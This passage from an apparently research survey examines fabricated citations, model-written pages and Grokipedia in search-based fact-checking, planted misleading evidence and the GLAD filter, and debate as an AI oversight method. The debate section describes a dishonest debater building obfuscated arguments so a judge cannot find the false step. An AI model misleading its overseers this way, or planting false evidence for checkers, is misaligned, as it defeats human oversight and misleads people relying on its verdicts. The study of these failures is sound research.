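Rules that compare only titles miss some fabrications. Of the 30 fabricated citations that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real paper's title with invented or wrong authors, and sometimes a wrong venue or year. Zhao and colleagues compared only titles, as did *GhostCite*, so both methods would have accepted all 17. These hybrids outnumbered the pure inventions in this small sample, though Zhao and colleagues think they are relatively rare.

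Some of the variation is real. The same method gave a rate nine times as high for SSRN as for bioRxiv, so the field seems to matter, or at least the sort of manuscript people post there. Nobody knows the level of fabricated citations to within a factor of ten, but it is rising everywhere. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At the main conference in computing education, fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

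### Invented authors with genuine identifiers

Fabricated references cite works that don't exist. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), the preprint that traced Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, found real documents credited to nonexistent people. The researchers first asked models for fictional experts. Elena Vasquez appeared in about two thirds of the answers from one version of Anthropic's Claude, and Aris Thorne appeared in 93% of those from a version of Google's Gemini. The researchers then searched the web and academic databases for these names.

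Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where anyone with a free account can upload a document and receive a DOI, the standard permanent identifier for academic works. Two nonexistent journals had turned up alongside the invented authors, and a search by journal name alone returned 1,655 records by invented authors. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent, with 77 papers. The records carry publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite, which registers Zenodo's identifiers, logged 99% of the records in March and April 2026.

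A checker who follows one of these identifiers will find a document with a title, authors, a journal and a plausible date. The document exists, so it correctly passes an existence check, but its stated authors, date and journal acceptance are false. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655, and Brzozowski and Chung found that the contamination had not yet spread to the reference lists of real papers. The figure therefore counts documents that somebody has placed where indexes could pick them up, and it should not be added to the count of fabricated references.

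### A fabricated precedent in a court order

Even opposing lawyers, who have good reason to check citations, can miss a fabricated one, as happened in a California custody dispute over a dog named Kyra.

A lawyer cited *Marriage of Twigg*, a case that doesn't exist. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* traces the citation to an article on Reddit that a friend sent to the client, who brought it to a family dinner where the lawyer, the client's cousin, was present. The law firm AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* adds that the lawyer later admitted using AI for legal research and said the case might have come from an AI tool. The opposing lawyer, who lost, drafted the written order for the judge and included *Twigg* in it, and the judge signed it. When the opposing side finally challenged the citation on appeal, the lawyer who had introduced it offered a corrected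 citation, which was also fictitious.

In March 2026 the appeals court ruled that the trial court had been wrong to rely on fictional cases, but it let the order stand because the losing side had drafted it and objected far too late, as ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* reports. So a real court's signed order now cites *Twigg*. Someone who looked up *Twigg* and found only that order would have a more credible-looking source than most citation-only entries provide.

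Checking doesn't help if nobody acts on the result. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a lawyer did look up the other side's precedent and told the trial court that it didn't exist. The judge's ruling relied on it all the same, in a passage that matched the brief almost word for word, down to a missing space. The appeals court reversed the ruling. (Its opinion doesn't say whether AI had invented the case.)

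### Low rates and working registries

These numbers are arguably small. Even on SSRN, 98% of references are not fabricated, and in PubMed Central only about one in 370 is. Registries also make wholly invented references easy to detect. In the orthodontics test, the researchers checked 143 DOIs from answers in which they had been unable to verify anything, and none was in the Crossref registry or led anywhere. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) suggests that ordinary chatbots can check whether an identifier works, whether the title and authors match it, and whether the indexes agree with one another. An editor who requires a working identifier also avoids being misled by citation-only entries, but has to query real works that have no identifier.

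A fabrication rate this low is reassuring about the literature as a whole, but less so for an editor, who handles many reference lists. If fabrications fell at random at arXiv's rate of 0.39%, a list of 40 references would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one. The real chance is lower because fabrications cluster to some extent.

Low rates of fabrication also make screening less efficient, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. With those error rates, a batch of 1,000 arXiv references would produce about four correct alarms and 505 false ones. HaluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 faulty references. The test used only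 three documents, and better tools will surely come. For now, the lookups take little effort, but a person still has to sort the results.

Checking identifiers can also miss fabrications. Denny and colleagues found a reference with the right title and DOI that credited three prominent researchers who had nothing to do with the paper. A tool that only tests whether the DOI works would accept this reference and the Zenodo records too, because a working link shows only that it leads to something. Identifiers and dated archives can do more when people use them deliberately as a remedy.

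### Real works that don't support the claim

The lawyer who cited *Twigg* in the dispute over Kyra made another bad citation, to *Teegarden*. That case is real, but she gave the wrong reference for it, and it doesn't support her point. The citation would have passed a check against any registry once the reference was corrected, so somebody had to read the case to discover the other problem.

None of these audits measured how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues' view that it is more common than fabrication is plausible, but it is only a judgement. The problem predates ChatGPT. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 analysis which found that authors in their field had misreported the conclusions of papers they cited.

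AI may have increased the number of references that no author has read. In the *GhostCite* survey, 13 of 75 AI users said they cite papers suggested by an AI tool without reading them. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with fabricated references, the real references also lean towards prominent authors, as the fabricated ones do, which suggests that a model chose many of the real ones too. If so, an editor who can't find one reference has reason to doubt that the author read the others.

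Acting on that warning takes time. If it takes one minute to look up a reference and 15 to read enough of the work to see whether it supports the sentence, an editor needs 40 minutes to check that 40 references exist and ten hours to check that they support the text. These figures are invented but modest. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* recommends only spot checks for citations that don't support the text, since current automated tools handle them unreliably. In medicine, misreading a real study can do as much harm as inventing one. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that both can distort estimates of risk and recommendations for treatment. The low rates in the audits are reassuring about invented references, but they don't measure how often real ones are misread.

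### How often an entry misleads a checker

The case for worrying about citation-only entries also lacks a number. The chance that a fabricated reference gets past a checker because of such an entry is a product,

$$P(\text{misled})=f\times e\times a,$$

where $f$ is the share of references that are fabricated, $e$ is the share of those that have a citation-only entry, and $a$ is the probability that a checker who finds the entry accepts the reference because of it. The audits give a wide range for $f$. Zhao and colleagues show that citation-only entries are multiplying, which bears on $e$. None of the audits measured $a$.

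The only evidence is anecdotal, such as ChatGPT's verdict on the Williamson article and the papers that cite "Distraction-based attack prompts". People noticed these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often a checker opens a citation-only entry, finds nothing there and rejects the reference. Badalova and Mayr's tool tests can't show this either, because they did not separate out citation-only entries and none of the five tools lists Google Scholar among its main databases.

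An experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could collect a few hundred citation-only entries and write to the supposed authors and journals to learn which works are real. They could then mix these with invented titles that have no entry, ask editors, librarians and AI checkers to judge which works are real, and compare how often they accept invented titles with and without an entry. A difference of five percentage points would mean that citation-only entries are a nuisance, while a difference of 60 would mean that a Google Scholar search is close to useless for the references that most need checking.

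## What happens to search-based fact-checking as the web fills with model-written pages

An editor who doubts a reference can look it up in a registry or a publisher's archive. Claims about a company, a battle or a side effect usually have no registry, so a checker searches the web and reads the results. The checker can't easily tell how much of that text a model wrote, because web pages are rarely labeled as AI-written.

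Druck and Smith, who work at the search-marketing firm Graphite, estimated in *RAG Collapse* (2026) how many of the pages ChatGPT cites are AI-generated. They collected the pages it cited in answer to about a thousand questions and ran them through GPTZero, a program that guesses whether a model wrote a text. GPTZero classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in early June.

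The choice of questions probably raises these figures. Most questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and marketers have strong reasons to produce pages that answer such questions. For the rest, which mainly asked for advice, the share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. None of the questions asked for a plain fact. The overall figures have a margin of error of about one percentage point, which covers sampling error but not the detector's mistakes.

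Some evidence points in the other direction. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health sites, research sites and regulators have climbed the list of sites ChatGPT cites most in the United States, while explainer sites have fallen. Both findings can be true, since a list of the most-cited sites leaves out the thousands of minor pages that ChatGPT cites once or twice. Southern adds that most answers to logged-out users involved no search. When ChatGPT doesn't search, someone using it to check a claim gets whatever the model retained from training.

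### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the clearest example of a model-written reference work that other models consult. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia in October 2025, and its model Grok writes the entries. *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) reports that xAI used material from Wikipedia to generate them.

In January 2026 the Guardian tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.2, and found that it cited Grokipedia in some answers. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* says the topics included the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and the British historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that ChatGPT reportedly also used information from Grokipedia without citing it. If so, readers who distrust Grokipedia would not know to discount that information.

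Ahrefs, another search-marketing firm, found that Grokipedia appeared in about 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts (2%), and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (21%). beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, which quotes these figures from The Verge, says chatbots often cite Grokipedia on niche or highly specific factual questions. A checker is likely to find few other pages on such questions. An analyst quoted there says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tend to cite Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among its first sources.

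*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports that by March, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but about 1,600 times as much search traffic, so AI systems cite Grokipedia far more than one would expect from its human readership.

A claim that appears in both encyclopedias may come from only one source. Law compared 10,000 pairs of their articles on the same subjects and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.79, on a scale where 1 is identical. Other pages that rank for the same search terms averaged about 0.61. Encyclopedia articles on the same subject would be similar even without copying, so the comparison alone proves little. Combined with xAI's use of Wikipedia, though, it is a good reason not to count the two encyclopedias as independent sources.

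Some of Grokipedia's errors began with people. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recounts that Grokipedia's original entry about her accused her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The team had not done this. The entry's source was a human commentator, so a checker who found the claim on Grokipedia would have been reading a person's false story presented as a reference entry.

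Grokipedia can also go out of date without showing it. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages for which readers had suggested edits. They found no decision on any suggestion in the three months to August. None of about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April had changed. The entry on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's June share offering, so a checker relying on it could have accepted the claim that SpaceX had never sold shares to the public.

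The record of past edits was unreliable too. After a mass rewrite in March, the log listed many accepted edits as rejected, even though several of them were still in the text. That makes it hard to trace how a sentence got into an entry. According to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), Grok had started checking some entries and processing suggestions again by the end of September.

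### Why search models may rank model-written text higher

A search returns a handful of pages out of millions, so what a checker reads depends on how pages are ranked as well as on how many model-written pages exist. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers, a common kind of search model, rank text from language models above human text with the same meaning. Dense retrievers turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then put the passages whose lists are closest to the query's first.

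Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the experiment with four dense retrievers and got the same result. All four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large and commonly used collection of search queries matched with relevant passages. To find out whether this training caused the preference, the researchers also tested retrievers that had not yet been trained on it.

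Each test collection held two versions of every passage, the human original and a rewrite by Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The table shows how often a retriever called Contriever ranked each version of the right passage first. The results are for the NQ320K collection, which pairs questions with passages that answer them.

| What Contriever had learned from | Human version first | Llama 2 version first |
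|---|---|---|
| Text without labelled queries | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| NQ320K, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| NQ320K, passages rewritten by Llama 2 | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Contriever mildly preferred human text until it was trained on MS MARCO, and training on other human passages made that preference much stronger. So the bias toward model-written text is not built into this kind of search model. A search company could reduce it by choosing different training text, or accidentally make it worse if the web text it collects for training is increasingly model-written.

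Training on MS MARCO had a less consistent effect than Xion and Nejdl describe. In their eight test cases (four retrievers on two collections), Llama 2's version came first more often in four before the training and in seven afterwards. But in three cases, the training weakened or reversed an existing preference for Llama 2's text. Some of the retrievers that the researchers trained themselves also became much worse at finding the right passage in either version, which makes them poor stand-ins for a commercial search engine.

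Nobody has explained the preference. One theory was that retrievers rank predictable text higher, and that models write more predictably than people do. If so, a retriever should usually rank higher whichever version is more predictable to it. Xion and Nejdl found that this happened about half the time, about what chance would produce. Contriever did so only 42% of the time on a collection of scientific claims.

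This bias does little direct harm to a fact-checker, because the two versions of a passage contain the same facts. It matters when a human page contains something that the model-written ones lack, such as a correction. Commercial search engines also use other signals, including links from other sites, and these seem to lower Grokipedia's ranking. Law found that Grokipedia's pages appear at an average position of 41 in search results, compared with 12 for Wikipedia's. AI Overviews, which rely heavily on the ordinary results, seldom cite Grokipedia.

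### When eight of the ten results are synthetic

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company NAVER, tested how model-written pages affect answers based on web search. They took 1,000 questions with reference answers from MS MARCO and fetched ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 new pages per question, which the researchers added one at a time until 20 of the 30 pages, or 67%, were synthetic.

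They did this with two kinds of page. For the search-optimised pages, GPT-5-nano combined some of the ten originals into an article and added keywords to help it rank. For the misleading pages, it wrote clickbait without using the originals, then replaced facts with plausible false ones.

At each stage a ranker chose ten pages. One ranker used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and the other was GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano then answered the question and cited the pages it had used. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answer with the reference. The table gives the results once 67% of the pages were synthetic.

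| Pages added | Ranking | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised | Keywords | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Search-optimised | Model | 80.0% | 81.7% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | Keywords | 19.0% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | Model | 0.1% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

This is reassuring for anyone who cares only about the verdict, because the answers got no worse even when synthetic pages filled eight of the ten places. The search-optimised pages may even have been better evidence than the pages from Google. GPT-5-mini judged 67% of the search-optimised pages correct, compared with 52% of the Google pages, perhaps because an article that combines several pages is more likely to contain the answer than any one of them.

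The misleading pages did little damage either. When keyword ranking returned some of them, GPT-5-nano almost never cited them. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, and with 1,000 questions some of that drop could be chance.

Yu and colleagues consider the same numbers a warning and call the system's state "deceptively healthy". The search-optimised pages added no evidence, since GPT-5-nano generated them all from the ten originals. The earlier Bayes calculation for copies applies here too, so a checker who sees eight of the generated pages agree has no more support for a claim than the originals gave.

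When synthetic articles crowd out the original pages, a fact-checker is also more likely to miss a denial, and seeing one denial can be enough to prevent a positive verdict. Suppose one of the ten original pages is Williamson's account of the article he never wrote. If only two of the originals, chosen at random, remain in the top ten results, his account has a 20% chance of being there. Some of the synthetic articles might repeat his denial, but those that drew on other pages would not.

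The accuracy figures can't show which reading is right, because about three answers in ten were wrong throughout. A checker needs to know whether more pages supported those wrong answers at the end than at the beginning. If four pages used to support a wrong answer and six contradicted it, but nine now support it, the checker has lost a warning even though accuracy is the same. The paper doesn't include these page counts.

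The good result for misleading pages may also be partly due to how GPT-5-nano made them. Unlike the search-optimised pages, they were false and also lacked the originals' content and keywords. The ranker may have rejected them as clickbait or as a poor match for the question, rather than for their errors. A page that reuses most of a good article but gets one fact wrong would be a harder test.

GPT-5-nano may have learned many of the answers in training, because MS MARCO is an old and widely used collection. The paper doesn't report how often the model was right without any pages. If some of its accuracy came from training, the result would transfer badly to recent or obscure claims, for which people most need a search.

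### When a model retrieves its own articles

*RAG Collapse* examines a tighter loop, in which a model answers a question, somebody publishes the answer as an article, and the model finds that article the next time anyone asks. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. The name echoes model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when developers train models on model output, but here nobody retrains the model.

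Druck and Smith began each simulation with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In every round, a model wrote ten answers from the pages in front of it. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which became available as sources in the next round. The researchers did this in three ways:

- **Replace All** put self-written articles in place of every page after each round.
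- **Replace One** put a self-written article in place of one page per round.
- **Search** added one article per round to a pool that kept all the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages.

The researchers called a question collapsed when all ten answers in a round were essentially the same. Answers to a comparison question had to name exactly the same restaurants, products or people, while for an advice question, the answers in every sampled pair had to be paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the version ChatGPT used at the time, on 101 comparison questions.

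| Simulation | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replace One | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Search | 2.0% | 77.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also collapsed on most questions. When the researchers added no self-written articles, the answers kept their variety.

One of Druck and Smith's questions to GPT-5.2 was who the best current streamers were on Twitch, a live-video site. At first the model gave a different list each time. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who had been in half of the original answers was now in all ten, while another who had often appeared was gone. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different names survived, so the final list depended a good deal on luck.

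A single self-written article caused most of the collapse seen with a full set. After one replacement in Replace One, when between a tenth and a fifth of the pages were self-written, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed. The figure at the same stage was 28.7% when every page was self-written.

This is partly because the models cited their own articles so often. At that stage, GPT-5.2 Chat's citation rate was 7.4% for original pages by people, 9.4% for original pages that GPTZero classed as AI-generated, and 38.9% for its own articles.

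GPT-5.2 rated the self-written pages higher for directness, relevance and organisation, but this did not fully explain why they were cited more often. Among pages with full marks on all three, the citation rate was 38.2% for self-written pages and 13.3% for originals. In a statistical model that accounted for eight quality scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, and being AI-generated added nothing.

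Druck and Smith interpret this as a bias towards the model's own text, though they can't tell whether the model favors the familiar style or the familiar answer. The articles' completeness could also explain the result. The model had written each article from an answer that drew on all the original pages, so the article gathered their main points in one place, and almost any sentence in the next answer could cite it. The quality scores include thoroughness, but a five-point scale may not capture that advantage. Separating these explanations would require giving the model an equally complete article by a different model, which Druck and Smith leave to later work.

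There is weak evidence of the same preference in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, where GPT-5-nano both wrote the synthetic pages and answered the questions. When a third of the pool was synthetic and the ranker matched keywords, synthetic pages made up 43% of the top ten results but 56% of the citations. The synthetic pages were also correct more often than the originals, which may fully explain the gap.

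### Losing variety and getting facts wrong

*RAG Collapse* uses only questions that have more than one good answer. Druck and Smith excluded factual questions, such as which players an American football team drafted in 2023, because good answers to those should agree from the start. The 79.6% therefore measures lost variety, not how often a fact-checker would reach a false verdict.

The same mechanism could still affect facts a model is unsure about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the available pages disagree about the year of a battle and the model gives the right year in seven answers out of ten. Somebody publishes an article based on one of those answers, and from then on the model always follows the article. Across many such questions, the model will settle on the right year for 70% and the wrong year for 30%, so its average accuracy will stay at 70%.

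The errors become harder to see after the article appears. Before then, a user who asked the question five times would get conflicting answers in about 83% of cases. Afterwards, the model gives the same year every time, whether or not it is correct. A test that measured only accuracy, like Yu and colleagues', would show no change.

It is unclear how closely real fact-checking would follow this pattern. There is little basis for choosing one list of streamers over another, but search results may include an archive or a museum's own page that shows a date is wrong. The simulations also left out new pages written by people, which might preserve some disagreement. However, the Search simulation kept every original page in the pool and still collapsed on most questions.

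### Filtering the evidence

Druck and Smith doubt that removing AI-generated pages from search results would be enough. Detectors can do well on text that a model wrote unaided, but they can fail when the text is paraphrased or comes from a new model, and less is known about how well they work on text that a person has edited. In the simulations, a single self-written article could start a collapse, so a filter would need to catch nearly all such articles.

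A detector also tests for the wrong thing, because it checks who wrote the text rather than where its claims came from. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article using its answer, no detector will flag the article, yet it is no more independent of the model than one the model wrote. And a perfect filter would discard the weather service's model-written rain-gauge report, which is a good source.

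Another approach is to look for evidence that doesn't fit with the rest. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, developed a filter called GLAD that does this. It retrieves 20 sentences for a claim and gives each a suspicion score based on how far its meaning is from that of the other 19 and how unusual its vocabulary is among them. GLAD discards the ten most suspicious sentences and passes the rest to the model that gives the verdict.

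The researchers tested GLAD on two sets of claims after planting misleading sentences that a language model had written. GLAD removed between 70% and 86% of the planted sentences. On the harder set, where each claim gets one of six ratings from false to true, the planted sentences cut the checker's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from about 0.27 to 0.14, and GLAD brought it back to about 0.24. On the easier set, which has three ratings, the planted sentences lowered the score so little that the drop is hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

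Neither vocabulary nor meaning was enough on its own to score the evidence. Vocabulary alone caught at most 27% of the planted sentences, and most of what it discarded was good evidence, but combining it with meaning improved the results. RAGDefender, an older filter that reportedly detected 94% of cruder planted text, caught between 27% and 38% here. GLAD did almost no harm when no sentences had been planted, so an operator could leave it on.

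Qazi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All the planted text came from one fairly small model, and none of it was written with GLAD in mind. The verdicts came from a small classifier, and a large language model might be harder or easier to mislead. The planted sentences appeared only in the classifier's training evidence, while the evidence it used to judge new claims was clean. The experiment therefore shows how bad training evidence can damage a checker and how a filter can repair much of the damage, but it doesn't test what happens when a search returns a bad page.

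A filter like this also depends on good evidence being in the majority. The planted sentences never made up much more than a third of the results the researchers report. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, synthetic pages held eight of the top ten places. If those eight repeated a false claim in similar words and a ninth page denied it, the denial would be the outlier. For the Williamson article, such a filter might keep the reference lists and discard Williamson.

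### Checking facts against a live web

None of these studies checked factual claims against the live web when some of the pages were self-written, which is the experiment that would answer this section's question. Yu and colleagues used factual questions, but with a fixed pool of pages, and they name tests on the live web as future work. Druck and Smith used self-written sources but no factual questions. Qazi and colleagues checked facts, but against clean evidence. The closest case so far is bixonimania, an invented disease that reached chatbots through the real web, but it was one claim with nothing to compare it with.

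Researchers could start with several hundred claims that official records can confirm or refute, half of them true, favoring recent or obscure ones that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. For each false claim, they would have the model that does the fact-checking write an article repeating it. The model would then run an ordinary web search to check the claim, and a program would add the article to the results.

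For comparison, one group of claims would get no extra page, and others would get an article making the same false claim, written by a different model or by a person. If the checker accepted more false claims with any of these articles than with none, bad pages would be a problem whoever wrote them. If it accepted still more when it had written the article itself, the preference for a model's own writing that Druck and Smith found in lists and advice would extend to facts. Results on the true claims would show whether the checker had just become more likely to accept any claim.

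Adding the pages directly to the search results lets researchers avoid publishing several hundred false articles, which other people's searches would keep finding after the experiment ended. But this method doesn't show whether a search engine would have ranked the articles highly enough for a checker to see them. To learn that, researchers would have to find false model-written pages that are already online and record where they appear in the results.

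## Whether debate and critique can expose a bad source

A search-based checker reads whatever the search returns, and nobody involved gains by attacking a bad page, whereas debate gives a participant a reason to attack it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The method depends on their claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can settle for any particular setting.

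Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument, but if both debaters are skilled, each has already chosen the strongest reply. The two-week figure is the kind of fact people look up. If it comes from a page that a model made up, Bob wins unless Alice notices the error and convinces the judge of it.

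### What the proofs take for granted

To find out how much a debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm. This judge can check a single debater's evidence for problems in NP. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can also settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

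One of their examples is counting the primes below 1,000, of which there are 168. If Alice says 169, she also has to say how many lie below 500. She correctly answers 95, which commits her to 74 in the upper half, where there are 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after at most ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and Alice loses.

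A judge can test a number without trusting either debater, but most claims about the world depend on a document. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge small pieces of a large source, such as part of a web page, but warn that debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". Otherwise it is like debating whether a coin came up heads when nobody will ever reveal the coin. A debater can quote a false page exactly and still mislead the judge about the world.

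The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with no limits. The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the task is, so a person could check a long contract by ruling on a few of its sentences. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge can settle any problem that debate can decide by looking at very little of the transcript, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover proofs, like the one for the conference schedule, to tasks that depend on human judgment.)

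Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question, and define the correct answer as the one that follows from the oracle's replies. The oracle can also represent other outside information, including search results. If a search returns a false page, the proof treats the page as correct, and the honest debater wins by defending the answer that follows from it. In another version of the theorem, the oracle's replies may be random, each independent of the others. That is a reasonable model of a human rater who sometimes makes mistakes, but a poor model of a false page, which can turn up in every search.

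Published papers serve as evidence in one of the newest protocols. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine that Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that two thirds of the published papers in an area are correct and support it. Everyone has agreed that a majority would be enough. If the assumption in fact lacks a majority, Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts in her favour:

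$$\frac{2/3-1/2}{2/3}=\frac{1}{4}.$$

If Bob picks one of Alice's papers at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one. Eleven picks raise the chance to about 96%. If Alice claims support from only 50 of 99 papers, a single bad one would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to read all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

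This saves a great deal of reading, but picking a bad paper doesn't prove that it is bad. In the protocol, a human judge rules on the last claim. If the judge recognises only half of the bad papers, each pick has a 12.5% chance of exposing one, and Bob needs 23 picks instead of 11 for a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If all the bad papers look sound to the judge, no number of picks will help. A majority vote also ignores whether the papers are independent. Ten papers that rest on the same unproven theory count as ten votes, even if Bob confirms that each reports its own results accurately.

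Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on these problems. All earlier theoretical work on debate treats it this way.

A debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can build an argument in which the opponent can only guess which step is false. A review that cites hundreds of papers could be such an argument. The opponent might be sure that its conclusion is wrong without knowing which paper to show the judge.

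### Experiments with a story that could not be wrong

The design of the early experiments ruled out bad sources. Irving and colleagues had two programs reveal six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The programs chose which pixels to show but could not falsify them. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% with the pixels the programs chose.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on text, using questions about old science-fiction stories. Two people who had access to the story argued for different answers before a judge who had not read it. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could quote up to 250 characters of the story in each turn, and the website highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared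 with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

Since the questions were about what happens in the story, the story could not be wrong. A judge who saw yellow text only had to ask whether the debater had left out something important. In 46% of the judges' errors, the debater with the right answer had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate had no advantage over a single adviser.

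Khan and colleagues used stories from the same collection in 2024, with language models as debaters, and found that debate helped weaker judges. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from debaters supplying evidence rather than from better checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise reports that when the debaters have no hidden information, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak judge model directly. Debaters can evidently guide a judge to the relevant lines of a reliable text, but these experiments did not test whether they can show that a text is unreliable.

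### Debates about real claims

Later experiments used factual claims instead of fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue over 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The judges were people with either mainstream or sceptical views of the pandemic. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. The adviser did the most harm when it argued for the false side and the judge had started out right. Judges kept the correct answer in only 49.3% of those sessions.

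These debaters cited sources that the researchers had supplied to both sides. A debater could misuse a source or quote it selectively, but neither side had to find out whether a source was genuine.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports debates with no source text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, and the judges chose an answer before and after the debate.

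| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The people started with low accuracy partly because the researchers recruited about half of them for holding a false belief about the topic. They finished at 57.6%, not far above chance, so the title's "correct their judgments" slightly overstates the result. Most of the models could already answer correctly, so they had less room to improve. All of the models were old by the end of 2026, and newer judges may do better.

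Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a false belief in their instructions. For these judges, debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%, which still left Gemini wrong about four times out of five. A belief that a model picked up from false pages in training might behave differently from one in its instructions.

### When a weak judge can use an objection

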